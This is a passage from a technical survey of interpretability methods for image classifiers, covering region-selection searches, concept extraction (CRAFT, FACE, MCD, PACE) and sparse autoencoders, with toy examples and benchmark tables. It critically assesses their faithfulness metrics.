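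Adding all k regions of the best set would close the whole gap between the current score and the best one, so by diminishing returns at least one of them closes at least 1/k of it. The greedy choice does at least as well, so after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the initial gap is left, which is less than 1/e.

The guarantee fails without diminishing returns. Suppose the model needs both the bill and the eye to recognise the head. Each scores 0 alone, but together they score 2.0, while a feather scores 0.5. A greedy search for two regions picks the feather first, gains nothing by adding the bill or the eye, and ends with a score of 0.5, a quarter of the best possible.

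Chen and colleagues' proof that their F is submodular and never decreases has gaps. For three of the four parts, it treats the gains as so small that their differences are roughly zero, which can't establish which gain is larger. The effectiveness part can also decrease when a region is added. If wing A and the feather are at distance 1, each has a nearest distance of 1 and the sum is 2. Adding an identical wing B reduces the nearest distance of both wings to 0, and the sum falls to 1. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that every added region contributes to the explanation, although this part is meant to detect redundant regions.

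### LiMA drops the assumption

*Less is more* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents LiMA, a successor to the 2024 method. The paper's October 2026 revision states that the score is neither submodular nor non-decreasing: regions can repeat each other's evidence, work only in combination, or count against the class. The greedy search is now a practical heuristic without a guarantee, and the same seems true of the 2024 method.

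LiMA usually divides the image into 49 superpixels, like those in LIME, and no longer needs a heat map to form them. It also changes the weights to 20 for consistency, 5 for collaboration, and 0.05 and 0.01 for the other two parts. It now takes confidence from the explained model's own output.

The search fills the ranking from both ends. In each round it adds the best region to the front, then takes the eight lowest-scoring candidates and moves one of them to the back. This reduces the evaluations of F from 1,225 to 805 and the model calls from 2,500 to at most 1,660. On ImageBind, a model that relates images to text and sound, it also lowered the insertion score, from 0.810 with the full greedy search to 0.746 with LiMA, while the deletion scores were almost equal.

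Chen and colleagues tested LiMA on several transformers, with 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each:

| Model | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | RISE | 0.618 | 0.195 |
| ViT-L | 2024 method | 0.672 | 0.127 |
| ViT-L | LiMA | 0.741 | 0.099 |
| Swin-L | RISE | 0.566 | 0.334 |
| Swin-L | 2024 method | 0.681 | 0.249 |
| Swin-L | LiMA | 0.763 | 0.137 |
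| CLIP ViT-L | RISE | 0.535 | 0.162 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 2024 method | 0.675 | 0.135 |
| CLIP ViT-L | LiMA | 0.744 | 0.093 |

RISE used 500 model calls per image. On ViT-L, that took about 4 seconds, compared with 17 for LiMA.

### Starting from a better set

A greedy search can't undo a poor first choice, as the example of the bill and the eye showed. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) therefore proposes two ways to find a good combination of regions first, and the greedy search continues from there.

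CoPAIR merges neighbouring regions into coarse blocks, tests every block alone and then tests pairs of the best blocks. TRACE draws random sets of exactly k regions and keeps the highest-scoring sets. It then makes the regions in those sets more likely to be drawn and repeats the process. Because it draws whole sets, it can find the bill and the eye together.

Gu and colleagues estimate how often this succeeds with five rounds of 32 sets. If 0.5% of all sets reach at least 80% of the best score, 160 random draws have a 55% chance of finding one. If each round multiplies the odds of drawing such a set by 1.5, a factor they assumed and did not measure, the chance rises to 88%.

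With 64 regions, starting the full greedy search from TRACE raised its insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868 on CLIP ViT-L/14, with fewer model calls. On ResNet-101, the score rose less, from 0.841 to 0.848, and the calls fell from about 4,080 to 3,730. CoPAIR did best on a convolutional version of CLIP, raising insertion from 0.668 to 0.704 with about 3,390 calls. But with TRACE, deletion got worse on both convolutional networks, from 0.130 to 0.142 on ResNet-101 and from 0.046 to 0.072 on the convolutional CLIP, probably because TRACE scores a set only by the model's output on the regions it keeps, without accounting for what is left in the rest of the image.

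### Searching for a high score on the same test

These insertion scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they appear. Consistency measures how well the model recognises the class from the selected regions, and the insertion test averages almost the same quantity over the same sequence of regions. Collaboration is similarly close to what the deletion test measures. A high score may therefore mainly reflect how well the search finds regions that score highly on consistency and collaboration.

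In LiMA's own results, the insertion and deletion scores closely follow the objective. On 100 images with a vision transformer, removing the objective's consistency part lowered insertion from 0.706 to 0.512 but improved deletion from 0.085 to 0.062. Removing collaboration worsened deletion to 0.223. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute insertion and deletion directly from the consistency and collaboration scores that the search records.

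The best defence of this method is to claim only that the selected regions are sufficient for the prediction under the masking used. If the model still predicts "albatross" with high confidence when it receives only the wing and the feather, that claim holds however someone found the regions. Searching for such a set is as legitimate as searching for a counterexample. It also gives less scope for artefacts than the optimised pixel masks that change how a model computes its prediction, because each of the 49 regions is either fully visible or black.

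But the model may not have relied on these regions when it had the whole image, even if they are sufficient for its prediction. The usual doubts about blacked-out images also apply, because superpixels can't be removed by leaving out whole patches.

µFidelity, a form of faithfulness correlation that the search does not optimise, gives a less favourable picture. On CLIP ViT-L, LiMA scored 0.333 and RISE 0.324, a tiny difference compared with their insertion scores. On ResNet-101, HSIC was clearly ahead of LiMA, with 0.581 against 0.420. This doesn't settle the matter either, because µFidelity expects the effects of regions to add up. It would penalise a correct explanation of a model for which one wing is as good as two.

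Chen and colleagues gave LiMA the correct labels for 2,000 photographs that CLIP had misclassified, and searched for regions that would raise CLIP's confidence in those labels. With at most a quarter of the image shown, CLIP's average confidence in the correct class was 0.568 for regions chosen by LiMA and 0.271 for those chosen by RISE. This could help locate what misled the model. However, a search over so many sets of regions might also find some support for a wrong label. Repeating the search with randomly chosen labels would show how much of the 0.568 reflects evidence in the photograph.

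### Several small sets may each be enough

In the example with two equivalent wings, {wing A, feather} and {wing B, feather} both score 2.5. The greedy search returns whichever wing scores slightly higher, and slightly brightening the other wing can reverse the choice. Both explanations are correct, but they share only the feather. Jiao and colleagues describe an older method, structured attention graphs, that avoids this by exploring several high-confidence regions for the same image. The reader then learns that there are alternatives, but the explanation is longer.

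Their work on geometric transformations shows most clearly how much the selection changes in practice. They ran LiMA's search on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and on mirrored copies, then divided the area the two selections shared by the area they covered together. They multiplied this score by the fraction of the image left uncovered if the selections together covered more than two thirds of it. The average score was 0.14 for ViT-B/16 and 0.15 for ViT-L/16, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

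These values are low even allowing for the penalty. Two random selections that each covered 55% of the image, the average area for ViT-B/16, would score about 0.08. Some of the disagreement may come from the model using different evidence in a mirrored image, and the measure can't distinguish this from an unstable search.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained the models so that the search would select corresponding regions in both versions. Agreement rose to 0.27 and 0.23, while accuracy fell by only about 0.3 percentage points. The selected area also shrank, which may account for much of the improvement. For ViT-B/16, the paper's tables give three different averages for this area after retraining, between 24% and 37%. Random selections of those sizes would mostly avoid the penalty and score between 0.14 and 0.23. The new explanations also describe the retrained models rather than the original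 ones.

Region selection is sparse by design, in that it can stop as soon as the selected regions are enough, but the original 55% is still more than half the photograph, which is too much for a short explanation.

Dividing the image differently can change the selected regions even more than mirroring it does. Chen and colleagues ran LiMA with superpixels and with segments from Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects and their parts. For a photograph of a ruddy turnstone, a shorebird, the selected regions covered 26% of the image with superpixels and 84% with segments. For a toaster, they covered 96% with superpixels and 5.5% with segments. Chen and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate failures, so such large differences may be rare. Randomness in the search also adds some variation, and Gu and colleagues report small differences between runs of TRACE.

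### Whether a segment is a concept

Like heat maps, selected regions offer no dataset-level explanation, and a person has to notice what the regions in different photographs have in common.

Explain Any Concept (Sun et al., 2023) uses segments from Segment Anything as its units and estimates a Shapley value for each. A segment that follows the outline of a wing is easier to name than a scatter of patches or superpixels. But the segments come from a different model, so their boundaries may not match what the classifier uses. Chen and colleagues point out that parts of one segment can even have opposite effects on the prediction.

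In their tests on CLIP ViT-L, Explain Any Concept scored 0.435 on insertion and 0.379 on deletion, while LiMA, using the same segmentation model, scored 0.715 and 0.191. LiMA's advantage on these two metrics comes partly from its design, but it also did better on µFidelity, with 0.295 against 0.157.

In the method's name, "concept" means a segment of a single image. Linking the wing in one photograph to the wing in another requires comparing the model's activations for segments from many images and grouping the similar ones, as methods that learn concepts from image crops do.

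## Concepts extracted from the model's activations

To link the wing in one photograph to the wing in another, a method has to compare how the model represents them. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) does this by cutting crops from many images and looking for patterns that recur in their activations. It splits the network into g, which turns an image into activations at a chosen layer, and h, which turns those activations into class scores.

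### Factorising crops of one class

To explain the class "albatross", CRAFT proceeds as follows:

1. Collect the images that the model labels "albatross", including those it gets wrong. Choosing only correctly classified images would hide the model's mistakes.
2. Cut crops from these images and enlarge each one to the model's input size. An older method, ACE, cuts out segments and fills the space around them with a plain colour, which can introduce artefacts.
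3. Run g on every crop and collect the activations as the rows of a matrix A. In a convolutional network, each row is the average over the crop's feature grid.
4. Factorise A ≈ UVᵀ by minimising ½‖A − UVᵀ‖², with no negative numbers in the strengths U or the dictionary V.
5. If a concept is hard to understand, take the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorise their activations at an earlier layer. Late layers pull images of one class together, which can merge several concepts into one.
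6. Rank the concepts by their effect on the class score, using Sobol indices.
7. Trace each concept back to the pixels of an individual image.

Sobol indices come from sensitivity analysis, which studies how uncertainty in a model's inputs affects its output. CRAFT multiplies each concept's strength by a random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation and computes the class score Y. The total Sobol index of concept i is

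Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all M except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y),

the share of the variance that remains, on average, when every other concept is held fixed.

For the toy albatross, Y = 2 · M_wing + 0.5 · M_feather. Both random numbers have the same variance, so wing has an index of 4 / 4.25 ≈ 0.94, feather 0.06 and sea 0. Wing supplies 80% of the score but gets 94% of the importance, because calculating the variance squares each contribution. Squaring also removes the sign, so a concept that lowers the score by 2 looks as important as one that raises it by 2. If the score depends on two concepts together, as in Y = M₁ · M₂, each has an index of 4/7 ≈ 0.57. These sum to more than 1 because each index includes the interaction.

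The last step needs the derivative of a concept's strength with respect to the activations. CRAFT finds the strengths for a new image by minimising ½‖g(x) − uVᵀ‖² over non-negative u, and the solution has no simple formula. But the minimum satisfies known equations, from which the implicit function theorem gives the derivative without differentiating through the solver's steps. With a single concept v and activation a, the solution is u = max(0, v · a / ‖v‖²). Its derivative is v / ‖v‖² if the concept is present and zero if v · a is negative. Any gradient-based heat map method can then explain u instead of the class score.

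In one of the paper's examples, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". CRAFT attributes the label mainly to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants". The "ski pants" concept comes from pictures of people clearing snow.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people predict a model's answers on new images. They divided participants' accuracy by that of people who had received no explanations:

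| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT without maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT did best on the first two tasks, although SmoothGrad came close on the leaves task, scoring 1.13. On the fox task, which involved complex model failures, people given CRAFT's explanations did slightly worse than people given none.

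The evidence for splitting concepts recursively is mixed. When people had to pick out the one crop in five that came from a different concept, sub-concepts raised non-experts' accuracy from 61% to 67% (p = 0.043). The gain for experts, from 70% to 75%, was not significant. In another test, participants judged whether a concept or its sub-concept better suited a crop, and chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time.

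### Adapting CRAFT to a vision transformer

CRAFT requires non-negative activations, and *Sparks of Explainability* repeats this requirement in its 2025 account of the method. Networks that end each layer with ReLU meet it, but a standard vision transformer doesn't. Each of its layers adds the outputs of linear maps to the existing vectors, and these outputs can be positive or negative. The final normalisation also subtracts the average of a vector's 768 entries, which makes some of them negative unless a learned shift compensates.

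Take a two-number activation, (0.8, −0.6). Non-negative factorisation can get no closer than (0.8, 0), which loses 36% of the squared length. There are ways round this, each with a cost:

- Adding 1 to every entry gives (1.8, 0.4), but part of the dictionary then has to describe the added constant.
- Storing positive and negative parts separately gives (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6). This keeps all the information but doubles the length of the vectors, and a reconstruction can contain both parts of the same entry.
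- Allowing negative numbers in the dictionary but not in the strengths keeps concepts additive, though one concept can now cancel another's entries.

CRAFT does appear in the 2024 comparison on vision transformers, so some adaptation is possible.

The crops cause a different problem, because a dictionary learned from them may describe activations that the model never produces for whole images. A crop of 64 by 64 pixels covers 16 patches of the original photograph. Enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, it becomes 196 patches, each showing a square less than five original pixels wide. The model then processes a wing in much finer pieces, at different positions in the grid and without the surrounding sea. In the whole photograph, attention would have mixed information from the sea into the wing's embeddings. Convolutional networks also respond to changes of scale and context, but unlike vision transformers,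 they don't mix information across the whole image from the first layer.

Collecting patch embeddings from whole images could avoid crops, but at the final layer these embeddings do not affect the class score, so every Sobol index would be zero. A version of CRAFT for this type of model has to factorise the class token or work at an earlier layer.

Using a separate dictionary for each class is optional, because the same factorisation could use images from the whole dataset. Separate dictionaries do not show whether two classes share a "wing" concept, and they make the strengths hard to compare. Doubling a dictionary column and halving its strengths leaves UVᵀ unchanged, so strengths have no common unit unless one fixes the length of the columns.

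CRAFT describes the astronaut photograph with a dictionary of concepts learned from images that the model labelled "shovel". If few of those images show spacesuits, the dictionary has no concept for them, and CRAFT must use the closest one available. The concept "ski pants" may therefore be what the model detected, or only the nearest match in the shovel dictionary. A dictionary shared by all classes could make it possible to distinguish these cases.

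### Why a close reconstruction can change the label

CRAFT fits its concepts to reconstruct the activations, without measuring the classifier's output on the reconstruction. This matters because a classifier can give a very large weight to a small part of the activation.

Suppose the activation for an albatross is a = (10, 0.1), where the first number measures brightness and the second the shape of the bill. The model predicts "albatross" over "gull" if the margin

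20 · a₂ − 0.1 · a₁

is positive. Here it is 2 − 1 = 1.

| Activation | Size of the error | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (10, 0.1) | – | 1.0 | albatross |
| Reconstruction A: (10, 0) | 0.1 | −1.0 | gull |
| Reconstruction B: (8, 0.1) | 2.0 | 1.2 | albatross |

Reconstruction A has an error of only 1% of the activation's length but changes the label, while reconstruction B has an error of 20% and leaves the label unchanged. A factorisation with few concepts will yield A rather than B, because its concepts represent the directions in which activations vary most.

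Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, make this argument in general terms and conclude that a small reconstruction error gives no control over predictions. That is slightly too strong, because an error δ changes the margin by w · δ, which can't exceed ‖w‖ · ‖δ‖. But this limit is of little use when the weights w are large.

Their experiments show that the problem occurs in practice. They took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. For the class "Train" in COCO, accuracy fell from 100% to 40%. On ten ImageNet classes, a related factorisation method, ICE, had a lower reconstruction error than CRAFT (0.296 against 0.451) but changed the predicted probabilities more. Checking only the predicted label can miss such changes. For "English springer", a breed of dog, both methods kept the correct label but changed the probabilities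 considerably.

### Adding the prediction to the objective

FACE keeps most of CRAFT's procedure but changes what the factorisation minimises:

½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q).

Here p and q are the model's class probabilities for the original activations and the reconstruction, respectively. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they differ more. The penalty has weight λ. The network stays frozen, and only U and V change.

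A theorem called Pinsker's inequality turns the divergence into a limit on the change in the probabilities:

Σ |p − q| ≤ √(2 · KL(p ‖ q)).

If p = (0.7, 0.3) and q = (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is 0.082 and the limit is 0.406, just above the true total change of 0.4.

The guarantee holds for any method's reconstruction, and FACE's contribution is to look for one with a small divergence. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, the average divergence was 0.220 for FACE and 0.240 for CRAFT. These give limits of 0.66 and 0.69, either of which would allow about a third of the probability to move between classes. With MobileNetV2, the divergences were further apart, at 0.221 and 0.400. The inequality compares the outputs at only two points, so it doesn't support Bhusal and colleagues' inference that the softmax behaves almost linearly near the reconstruction.

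They then tested the explanations by removing concepts from the activations in order of importance, or adding them to a blank activation. The scores in the table are for ResNet-34 with 25 concepts per class. Higher scores are better, even for deletion, which here measures the accuracy lost.

| Dataset | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.835 |
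| ImageNet | FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.895 |
| COCO | CRAFT | 0.861 | 0.691 | 0.874 |
| COCO | FACE | 0.971 | 0.894 | 0.947 |
| CelebA (faces) | CRAFT | 0.953 | 0.604 | 0.901 |
| CelebA (faces) | FACE | 0.971 | 0.635 | 0.928 |

FACE leads throughout, but an uninformative explanation could also reach its near-maximum scores. Suppose the first concept for "albatross" is the average activation of all albatross crops and the other 24 are empty. Adding the first concept would restore the label, and removing it would leave nothing. Insertion would be 0.98, and deletion and the Gini index would both be 0.96, yet the explanation would show only that the image resembles other albatross images. FACE's published examples do show separate parts, such as a rabbit's fur, so its dictionaries contain more than this. But its scores can't rule out that one broad concept accounts for most of the prediction in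 many classes. Reporting the accuracy with only the top concept would show how often this happens.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the penalty. On ImageNet, the divergence was 0.302 for every penalty strength λ from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵ (the value used in the main ImageNet experiments) and higher for every larger λ tested. At the true minimum, a heavier penalty can't increase the divergence, so the optimiser was probably failing at those larger values. The starting point had a much bigger effect. For the class "Golf", replacing a random start with one based on a singular value decomposition, a standard way to find a matrix's main directions, raised deletion from 0.39 to 0.92 and lowered the divergence from 1.49 to 0.09.

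Two other results support using the penalty. Bhusal and colleagues report that a small penalty improved insertion and deletion, and replacing the KL divergence with the squared error in the class scores lowered deletion from 0.891 to 0.824. Running the same factorisation from the same start with λ = 0 would settle whether the penalty helps.

Bhusal and colleagues tested FACE only on the convolutional networks ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2, and they state that it is not directly suitable for vision transformers. They did not test whether people understand its concepts, which can look less natural than CRAFT's. For the class "gray hair", for example, CRAFT highlighted hair, while FACE highlighted facial features.

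### Dividing the class score among concepts

Another way to tie concepts to the prediction is to split the class score itself. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, represent a concept by a subspace, which can contain several directions, instead of a single vector. Their method clusters activations that lie near a common subspace and finds the main directions of each cluster. Whatever the concepts do not cover goes into a remainder, so every activation φ is exactly the sum of its parts φˡ. If only a linear step follows, with weights w, the class score splits in the same way:

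φ · w = Σₗ φˡ · w,

apart from a constant. Suppose the activation is (2, 1, 0.5), the weights are (1, 0.4, 0.2), and the first two entries represent wing and feather. Then wing contributes 2.0, feather 0.4 and the remainder 0.1, for a total of 2.5.

The sum is always exact because the remainder includes whatever the concepts miss. The size of the remainder is therefore important, and the completeness score measures it by projecting the classifier's weights for a class onto the concepts and calculating how much of the weights they cover. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, by Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, gives an example with a completeness of 0.66, where the concepts leave about a third of the weights uncovered.

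Completeness depends on how many dimensions the concepts span as well as on their quality. Random subspaces that together span half of the dimensions would cover, on average, half of the squared length of any weight vector. Vielhaben and colleagues point out that their method needs fewer concepts to reach a given completeness than methods with one-dimensional concepts do, but each of their concepts may use several dimensions, so a fair comparison would match the total number of dimensions.

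Contributions can add up exactly and still be unstable when two concepts are nearly parallel. With the concepts (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the activation (0, 1) splits into (−10, 0) and (10, 1). If both weights are 1, the contributions are −10 and 11. Their sum, 1, is correct, but a small change in either concept would change both contributions a lot.

Grobrügge and colleagues built HU-MCD, their version of MCD, because people found MCD's concepts hard to tell apart. HU-MCD takes candidate segments from Segment Anything, a segmentation model, and groups them by the activations they produce. To avoid filling the space around a segment, it passes a mask through the layers of the convolutional network and ignores values that come only from hidden areas. The rest of the method follows MCD, except that it scores segments instead of grid cells.

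In an online study, 41 people saw a test image with one region highlighted and had to match it to one of five concepts from the same class, each represented by example images. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Method | Correct matches | Concepts people found recognisable | Recognisable and described differently from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 61.0% |
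| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 37.8% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 38.4% |

As the last column shows, MCD scored low for matching because people often gave two of its concepts the same description, although they recognised half of the concepts individually. The study didn't include CRAFT. The researchers excluded participants who scored below 20%, which may raise all the averages slightly.

The matches show that the groups look coherent to people, but not that the model uses them. Part of the coherence comes from Segment Anything, whose training included outlines drawn by people. To test whether the model uses the concepts, Grobrügge and colleagues removed and restored them in 500 images. HU-MCD's ranking did better than ACE's and at least about as well as MCD's.

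Both HU-MCD experiments used a ResNet-50, and its masking works only for convolutional networks. A vision transformer could instead omit the hidden patches. Vielhaben and colleagues applied MCD to a vision transformer, arguing that its patches keep enough local information for a concept map. But dividing the score requires a linear step between the activations and the class. In a model that predicts the class from the class token, only the class token meets this requirement, so the method can measure how much the concept "wing" contributes but can't divide that contribution over the image.

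### Sparse autoencoders and the effect of a concept

Sparse autoencoders avoid two of CRAFT's difficulties with vision transformers. They can learn one dictionary from the patch embeddings of whole images in all classes, and the dictionary can contain negative numbers. For example, the activation (0.8, −0.6) is 0.8 times the concept (1, 0) plus 0.6 times the concept (0, −1).

For an activation x, the TopK version computes

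z = TopK(W_enc (x − b)),  x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The encoder W_enc computes a score for each concept. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder W_dec, whose columns are the concepts, turns the result back into an activation. The vector b is a learned offset. In the example above with k = 1, TopK keeps only the strength 0.8, so x̂ is (0.8, 0) and the error is (0, −0.6).

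Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². TopK can leave some concepts permanently unused, because a concept that never makes the top k does not affect the reconstruction, so training does not correct it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* therefore adds a second, weaker term that trains the unused concepts to reconstruct the remaining error. Neither term uses the class score, so a sparse autoencoder can make the same mistake as reconstruction A. The paper accepts autoencoders that leave less than 15% of the squared length unexplained, and it keeps the error in the model as a separate term.

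To find a concept's effect on the class score m, one can set its strength z to a reference value z′ and run the remaining layers again. With thousands of concepts this is slow, so the 2025 study estimates the effect from the gradient:

effect ≈ (∂m/∂z) · (z − z′).

The reference is the concept's median strength across the dataset, and m is the class's score minus the average score of all classes. Suppose "wing" has a strength of 0.5 in the albatross photograph and a median of 0.1, and m rises by 4 for each unit of "wing". The estimated effect is then 4 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 1.6.

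The estimate is exact only if m changes linearly. Like gradient heat maps, it can miss a concept whose effect has levelled off.

### Following concepts through the layers

The residual replacement model uses concepts to describe the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, at every layer. It estimates how strongly each concept affects the class score through a given concept in the next layer. To build an explanation, it starts with the k most important concepts in the last layer, then moves back one layer at a time, picking the concepts with the greatest effect on those already chosen.

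Calculating these effects for every pair of patches would be too slow, so the method averages each concept over all positions. This makes the calculation about 200 times faster, so explaining an image takes a few seconds. However, the links between concepts no longer show which patches exchanged the information.

The study covers a standard ViT-B/16, DINOv2 and CLIP. People examined and labelled 200 concepts in each layer, 6,600 in total. These are only a sample of the dictionary, since the concept numbers in one layer of the standard model run past 3,000. In every layer, the researchers and 16 outside participants found concepts easier to interpret than single neurons in a blind rating. Concepts in early layers respond to lines, corners and colours, and those in later layers respond to objects and their parts. One concept in the first layer detects L-shaped corners only if they lie within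 a single patch, which shows the influence of the patch grid.

The average recovery of 94.1% of the class score on the standard model came largely from better gradients:

| Choice of concepts, standard ViT-B/16 | Share of the score recovered | Influence on later concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.2% | 35.6% |
| By total effect on the score | 64.9% | 46.9% |
| By effect through concepts already chosen | 74.2% | 48.6% |
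| The same, with corrected gradients | 94.1% | 54.5% |

The correction removes noisy parts of the gradient that arise in attention and normalisation. The last column reports a test of whether the explanation follows the internal computation. The researchers switched off the chosen concepts in one layer and measured how much the chosen concepts in later layers weakened. Random choices also had a considerable effect, so 54.5% is weaker evidence than it appears. An older method adapted from convolutional networks scored slightly higher on this test (57.2%) but recovered only 56.3% of the class score. Concepts can therefore be strongly linked across layers without explaining the prediction well.

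With three concepts per layer, an explanation contains about 33 concepts, near the upper limit that people in the 2022 study accepted. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the concepts in layers 0 to 5 mainly represent green. Round shapes appear in layer 6 and round fruit in layer 8. A concept specific to Granny Smith apples appears in layer 9 and dominates the prediction. Some explanations also include the error term, which has an effect but no identifiable meaning.

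An intervention gives more direct evidence that the model uses these concepts. ImageNet photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and the explanation of one such photograph contained a graffiti concept that contributed to "freight car". The researchers found a misleading concept of this kind in each of seven classes, using one image per class, and switched it off. They then tested how well the model separated real members of the class from images that showed only the misleading feature. The average score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed (84.9% to 84.8%). A method that analyses all the training images of each class reached 0.917. The experiment shows that a concept identified in one photograph can affect the model's answers for many others. But because the seven classes were already known to have such problems, it doesn't measure how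 often a person would find an unknown one.

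## PACE: a method built to meet the criteria

CRAFT, FACE and sparse autoencoders all learn concepts by reconstructing activations, but only FACE also takes the prediction into account. Wang and colleagues' PACE (Probabilistic Concept Explainers) fits a single probability model to the patch embeddings, the predicted label and an altered copy of each image. It works like a topic model, which describes a document as a mixture of topics and assigns a topic to each word. PACE treats images as documents, patches as words and concepts as topics.

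### The probability model

PACE treats the transformer's outputs as if they came from a series of random draws. For an image with J patches and a dictionary of K concepts, the steps are:

1. Draw the concept vector θ from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α₁ to α_K. This distribution produces lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. If the parameters are small, most of the numbers are tiny.
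2. For each patch j, draw one concept, using the entries of θ as probabilities.
3. Draw the patch embedding eⱼ from that concept's Gaussian distribution, which has a centre μₖ and a covariance matrix Cₖ describing its spread. Repeat this J · aⱼ times, where aⱼ is the class token's attention to the patch in the last layer, averaged over the heads. With 197 patches, a patch with an attention of 0.2 counts as about 39 patches.
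4. Average the concepts of all patches with equal weight and draw the predicted label from a softmax of that average, using a learned weight ηₙₖ for each class n and concept k.
5. Draw a yes-or-no answer to whether an altered copy comes from this image. "Yes" is more likely if the two have similar average concepts and other images do not.

The transformer itself does nothing like this. PACE takes the embeddings, attention weights and label as given and infers the concepts that would best account for them. An exact calculation is infeasible, so PACE uses variational inference, which replaces the exact answer with a simpler distribution and adjusts that distribution to maximise an objective. The objective sums three terms, one each for the embeddings, the label and the altered copy.

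| Criterion | Part of PACE meant to serve it |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | the term for the predicted label |
| Stability | the term for the altered copy |
| Sparsity | the Dirichlet distribution of θ |
| Multi-level structure | μₖ and Cₖ for the dataset, θ for the image, concept probabilities for each patch |
| Parsimony | free choice of K |

Parsimony here covers only the number of concepts. A covariance matrix for embeddings of length 768 has 295,296 distinct entries, so the matrices for 100 concepts contain about 30 million numbers, roughly a third of ViT-Base's parameter count.

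### How PACE computes an explanation

For each image, PACE alternates between two updates until the values settle. One gives every patch its concept probabilities φⱼₖ:

φⱼₖ ∝ |Cₖ|^(−1/2) · exp[Ψ(γₖ) − ½ aⱼDⱼₖ + (Fₖ + Sₖ)/J].

PACE scales these so that they sum to 1 for each patch. The parts of the formula are:

- Dⱼₖ = (eⱼ − μₖ)ᵀ Cₖ⁻¹ (eⱼ − μₖ) is the squared distance from the embedding to the concept's centre, relative to the concept's spread.
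- Ψ(γₖ) favours concepts that are already strong in the image. Ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function.
- Fₖ = η_ŷₖ − Σₙ pₙηₙₖ favours concepts that point to the predicted label ŷ. Here pₙ is the probability that PACE's own label model currently gives to class n.
- Sₖ favours concepts that are strong in the altered copy and weak in other images.

The other update adds up the patches for the whole image:

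γₖ = αₖ + Σⱼ aⱼφⱼₖ.

θ is roughly γ divided by its sum. In the toy albatross example, the attention weights are 0.1 on each of the two wing patches, 0.2 on the feather and 0.6 on the sea. If each patch clearly belongs to its concept and every αₖ is 0.01, γ is (0.21, 0.21, 0.61, 0.01) for wing, feather, sea and grass, and θ is about (0.20, 0.20, 0.59, 0.01). If every αₖ is 1 instead, θ is (0.24, 0.24, 0.32, 0.20), so grass has a fifth of the strength although no patch shows it.

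The digamma function also helps make θ sparse. With the first set of values, it weights sea about 34 times as heavily as wing, although sea has only three times wing's strength. A patch that fits both concepts equally well is therefore assigned almost entirely to sea.

After a pass through all the images, PACE moves each concept's centre to the weighted average of the embeddings assigned to it,

μₖ = Σ aⱼφⱼₖeⱼ / Σ aⱼφⱼₖ,

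where the sums cover every patch of every image. It updates the covariance matrix with the same weights, and learns the weights of the label and copy terms by gradient steps. To explain a new image, PACE keeps the concepts fixed and repeats only the updates of φ and γ. The predicted label is still one of its inputs at this stage.

The published formulas are not entirely consistent. In the series of draws, each patch gets one concept whatever its attention, so attention should not affect the counts in γ. The objective also implies a factor of |Cₖ| to the power −aⱼ/2, but the printed update uses −1/2. In 768 dimensions, if one concept is 1% narrower than another in every direction, the printed factor favours it by more than 2,000 to 1, while the factor from the objective favours it by only 1.04 to 1 at average attention. The printed copy term also sums over all concepts, so it has the same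 value for every concept and no effect once the probabilities are scaled. (Sₖ above follows the objective instead.) The code behind the experiments may get all of this right, but the formulas alone are not enough to tell what it computes.

### The 2024 experiment

Wang and colleagues explained ViT-Base on four datasets. Color contains 2,000 synthetic images made by enlarging two-by-two pixel grids. One class has red and yellow areas on a black background, and the other has green and blue areas on the same background. The other three datasets contain photographs of 102 kinds of flower (Flower), 196 car models (Cars) and 200 bird species (CUB).

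Wang and colleagues compared PACE with SHAP, LIME, saliency maps, CRAFT and AGI, which integrates gradients along paths produced by adversarial changes to the image. PACE and CRAFT used 100 concepts each. The other methods scored each of the embedding's 768 dimensions, which the researchers treated as concepts. The LIME and SHAP results are therefore weak evidence about the heat maps these methods usually produce, which score areas of the image.

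| Method | Faithfulness, Color | Flower | Cars | CUB | Average stability (lower is better) | Average sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 2.02 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Saliency | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| AGI | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 1.74 | 0.04 |
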